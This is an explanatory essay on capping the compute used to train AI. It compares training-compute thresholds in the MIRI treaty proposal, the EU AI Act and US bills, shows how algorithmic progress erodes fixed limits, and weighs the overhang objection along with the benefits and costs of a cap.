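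Sixteen H100s running at a third of full speed would take 22 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost six years to reach 10²⁴. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore break the lower limit fairly easily but not the upper one. Both limits are strict by current standards, since DeepSeek's R1 used about four times the upper limit and xAI's Grok 4 about 500 times. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

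Lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several of these thresholds, and Congress Docket summarises another American bill, S. 2938. The costs in the table are based on $2 per H100-hour and chips running at a third of full speed, as before.

| Law or proposal | Threshold, FLOP | Cost of such a run | Effect above the threshold | Status |
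|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty, lower limit | 10²² | $17,000 | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI treaty, upper limit | 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | Ban | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | $17 million | Extra safety duties | In force |
| President Biden's 2023 order | 10²⁶ | $170 million | Reporting to the government | Revoked in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | $170 million | Safety duties | Vetoed in 2024 |
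| US Senate bill S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | $170 million | Government evaluation | Bill |

The American export rule of November 2026 is the closest thing to a hardware cap already in force. It requires a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than the computing power of about 750 H100s.

### Banning abilities instead of operations

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but gives no limit on computing operations. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

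The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the sponsors have said that current models can automate research, so the ban would seem to cover models already in use. Reason opposes the bill, but its reading of the sponsors' words is fair. The Associated Press gave the bill little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and the bill lapses when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar now wants a narrower law against AI that designs better AI.

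A ban based on compute can apply before training starts, because developers can calculate the size of a training run in advance. They can't reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do, so a ban based on abilities may take effect only after somebody has built the dangerous system. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less accurate as methods improve.

Sanders had already proposed limiting hardware in his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which was introduced in March and went to a Senate committee. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed AI safety legislation that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Frontier laboratories probably use less than half of the world's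 AI compute, so under such a freeze they could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s for 90 days, and a government bans clusters of that size. If better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, the same job would take about 3,300 chips after one year and 1,100 after two. The government would have to lower its limit just as fast to keep the same protection.

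The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress. Its last column shows how long until a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the MIRI treaty allows, could produce a model as good as Grok 4.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after two years | Time until 16 chips are enough | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2,800 | 10 years | 9.7 years |
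| 3-fold | 1,100 | 5.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 100 | 2.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 3 | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |

The right rate to use depends partly on whether some model already has the dangerous ability in question. The higher estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with existing models, so they apply to abilities that a model already has. Progress towards an ability that no model has reached should be slower.

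A cap would probably also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, because the largest gains depend on scale. The 1.9-fold rate is Forethought's estimate for a field limited to runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The MIRI limit is a million times higher, so the rate under it could well be faster.

*The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, concludes that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if algorithmic progress continued. At some point a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and no government could monitor every home computer. The paper classes this progress as almost impossible to reverse, because researchers can't unlearn a method. Since nobody can predict which discovery would make a cap unworkable, the paper recommends that governments start tracking chips now, even if they don't yet want a cap.

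Lawmakers could lower a threshold every year, but each reduction would cover more people and provoke more opposition. LawAI, a legal think tank, warns that fixed thresholds may become obsolete and need updating. S. 2938 would let the energy secretary write a new definition, though Congress would have to approve it.

### Why some proposals also restrict research

A cap on hardware would still allow plenty of research, since about half of the 36 methods in Barnett's list needed no more than eight H100s. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would have to restrict some research to slow AI progress for more than a few months.

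Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Even if a government lowered its threshold on schedule, one such invention could leave the threshold too high. A completely different kind of AI might need so little compute that thresholds would hardly matter.

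Their treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

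Such a ban would be hard to keep narrow. To cover Muon, one of the most useful methods of recent years, it would have had to include the volunteers who developed it, and so would apply to hobbyists renting a single machine for a few minutes.

AI systems that do research are a bigger problem for the plan, because governments can't monitor them by interviewing people. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train may need only a few to run. METR's finding that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research suggests that a treaty that doesn't restrict existing models may soon be too weak to achieve its purpose.

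### The overhang objection

Opponents of a temporary cap often argue that chip makers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding new methods while the cap was in force, so developers could suddenly train far larger and better models when it ended. Opponents call this accumulated potential an overhang. The sudden jump might be more dangerous than steady progress, because society would have less time to notice problems and adapt.

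Suppose chips and methods each improve threefold a year and developers use a constant share of their chips for training. Without a cap, effective compute grows ninefold a year, or 729-fold over three years. If a three-year cap stops large runs but changes nothing else, developers can make the whole 729-fold jump as soon as it ends, so the cap causes no lasting delay.

| During the three years | Growth in chips | Growth in methods | Jump at the end | Lasting delay |
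|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only large runs stop | 27-fold | 27-fold | 729-fold | None |
| Methods also improve at half the pace | 27-fold | 5.2-fold | 140-fold | 9 months |
| The stock of chips stays fixed | None | 27-fold | 27-fold | 18 months |
| Chips stay fixed and methods improve at half the pace | None | 5.2-fold | 5.2-fold | 27 months |
| Chips and methods both stop | None | None | None | 3 years |

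The first row understates how much caps would slow progress. Developers learn things from large runs that they can't learn from small ones, such as the flaw in the 2020 rule for balancing model size and data. After three years without large runs, they would have many such mistakes to find and fix, so the jump would probably be smaller and spread over a year or more.

Chip production might slow by itself, since investors would pay less for clusters that nobody could use to train a better model. But customers would still want more chips to run existing models. *The Closing Window* also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. A deliberate limit on production would reduce the overhang more, as the table shows, but it would also make existing AI scarcer.

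A government could also raise the cap in steps instead of lifting it all at once. This would prevent a sudden jump as long as the government controlled the timing, but not if the agreement collapsed or a country broke it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with plenty of chips could restart quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of current AI in the meantime. Scher and colleagues instead propose keeping the chips under monitoring, which leaves an overhang in place for as long as the treaty lasts, possibly decades.

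The objection is therefore strong against a short pause that stops only large training runs, but much weaker against a cap that also limits chips. Even a cap with no lasting effect would give people three more years to prepare for better models. Whether that time is worth a faster jump afterwards depends on how much they learn about controlling AI when they can't train the models they are worried about.

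### Benefits and costs

The main argument for a cap is that it would give safety researchers and governments more time. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it, and that other industries tolerate only far smaller risks. Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because only a few factories make the best chips and frontier training requires thousands of them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), two MIRI researchers compare an international halt with three alternatives, including light regulation and an American government project. They rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but list slower benefits from AI and difficult implementation among its drawbacks. These ratings are their judgements, and someone who thinks current safety methods are likely to work would rate the alternatives much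 better.

A cap on compute would be hard to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that countries could check each other's compliance, but mostly with technology that needs years of development. Until then, countries would have to give foreign inspectors far more access to their data centres.

A cap in one country would achieve little by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause because there is no international agreement. That same week, President Trump described AI as a race the United States had to win.

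The limits on training would harm science less than the limits on research. Four A100s would take about 40 weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, so most university groups could train their models without approval. But the Marin project's run of 10²³ FLOP would need approval, and larger university clusters would have to move into monitored facilities. Work on better optimizers or model designs might become illegal at any scale. Safety researchers could still study existing models, but they could not test their methods on larger ones.

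A compute cap would have mixed effects on competition. Any company with $1.7 million could do the largest legal training run, so the leading laboratories would lose much of the advantage they get from scale. But they could keep selling models they had already trained with hundreds of times as much compute as the cap allows. If better methods cut the compute needed for training threefold each year, a newcomer would still need more than five years to match Grok 4 legally, and a ban on such methods could make it impossible. Small laboratories would also find the paperwork and inspections harder to afford.

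Critics fear that a government could misuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but consider it smaller than the danger of a few company leaders controlling superintelligence.

A strict cap could also hurt research it wasn't meant to stop. Companies have committed trillions of dollars to data centres partly because they expect models to keep improving. If a government suddenly ruled that out, investors might withdraw from AI as they would in a bust, and even projects using far less compute than the cap allows could lose their funding.
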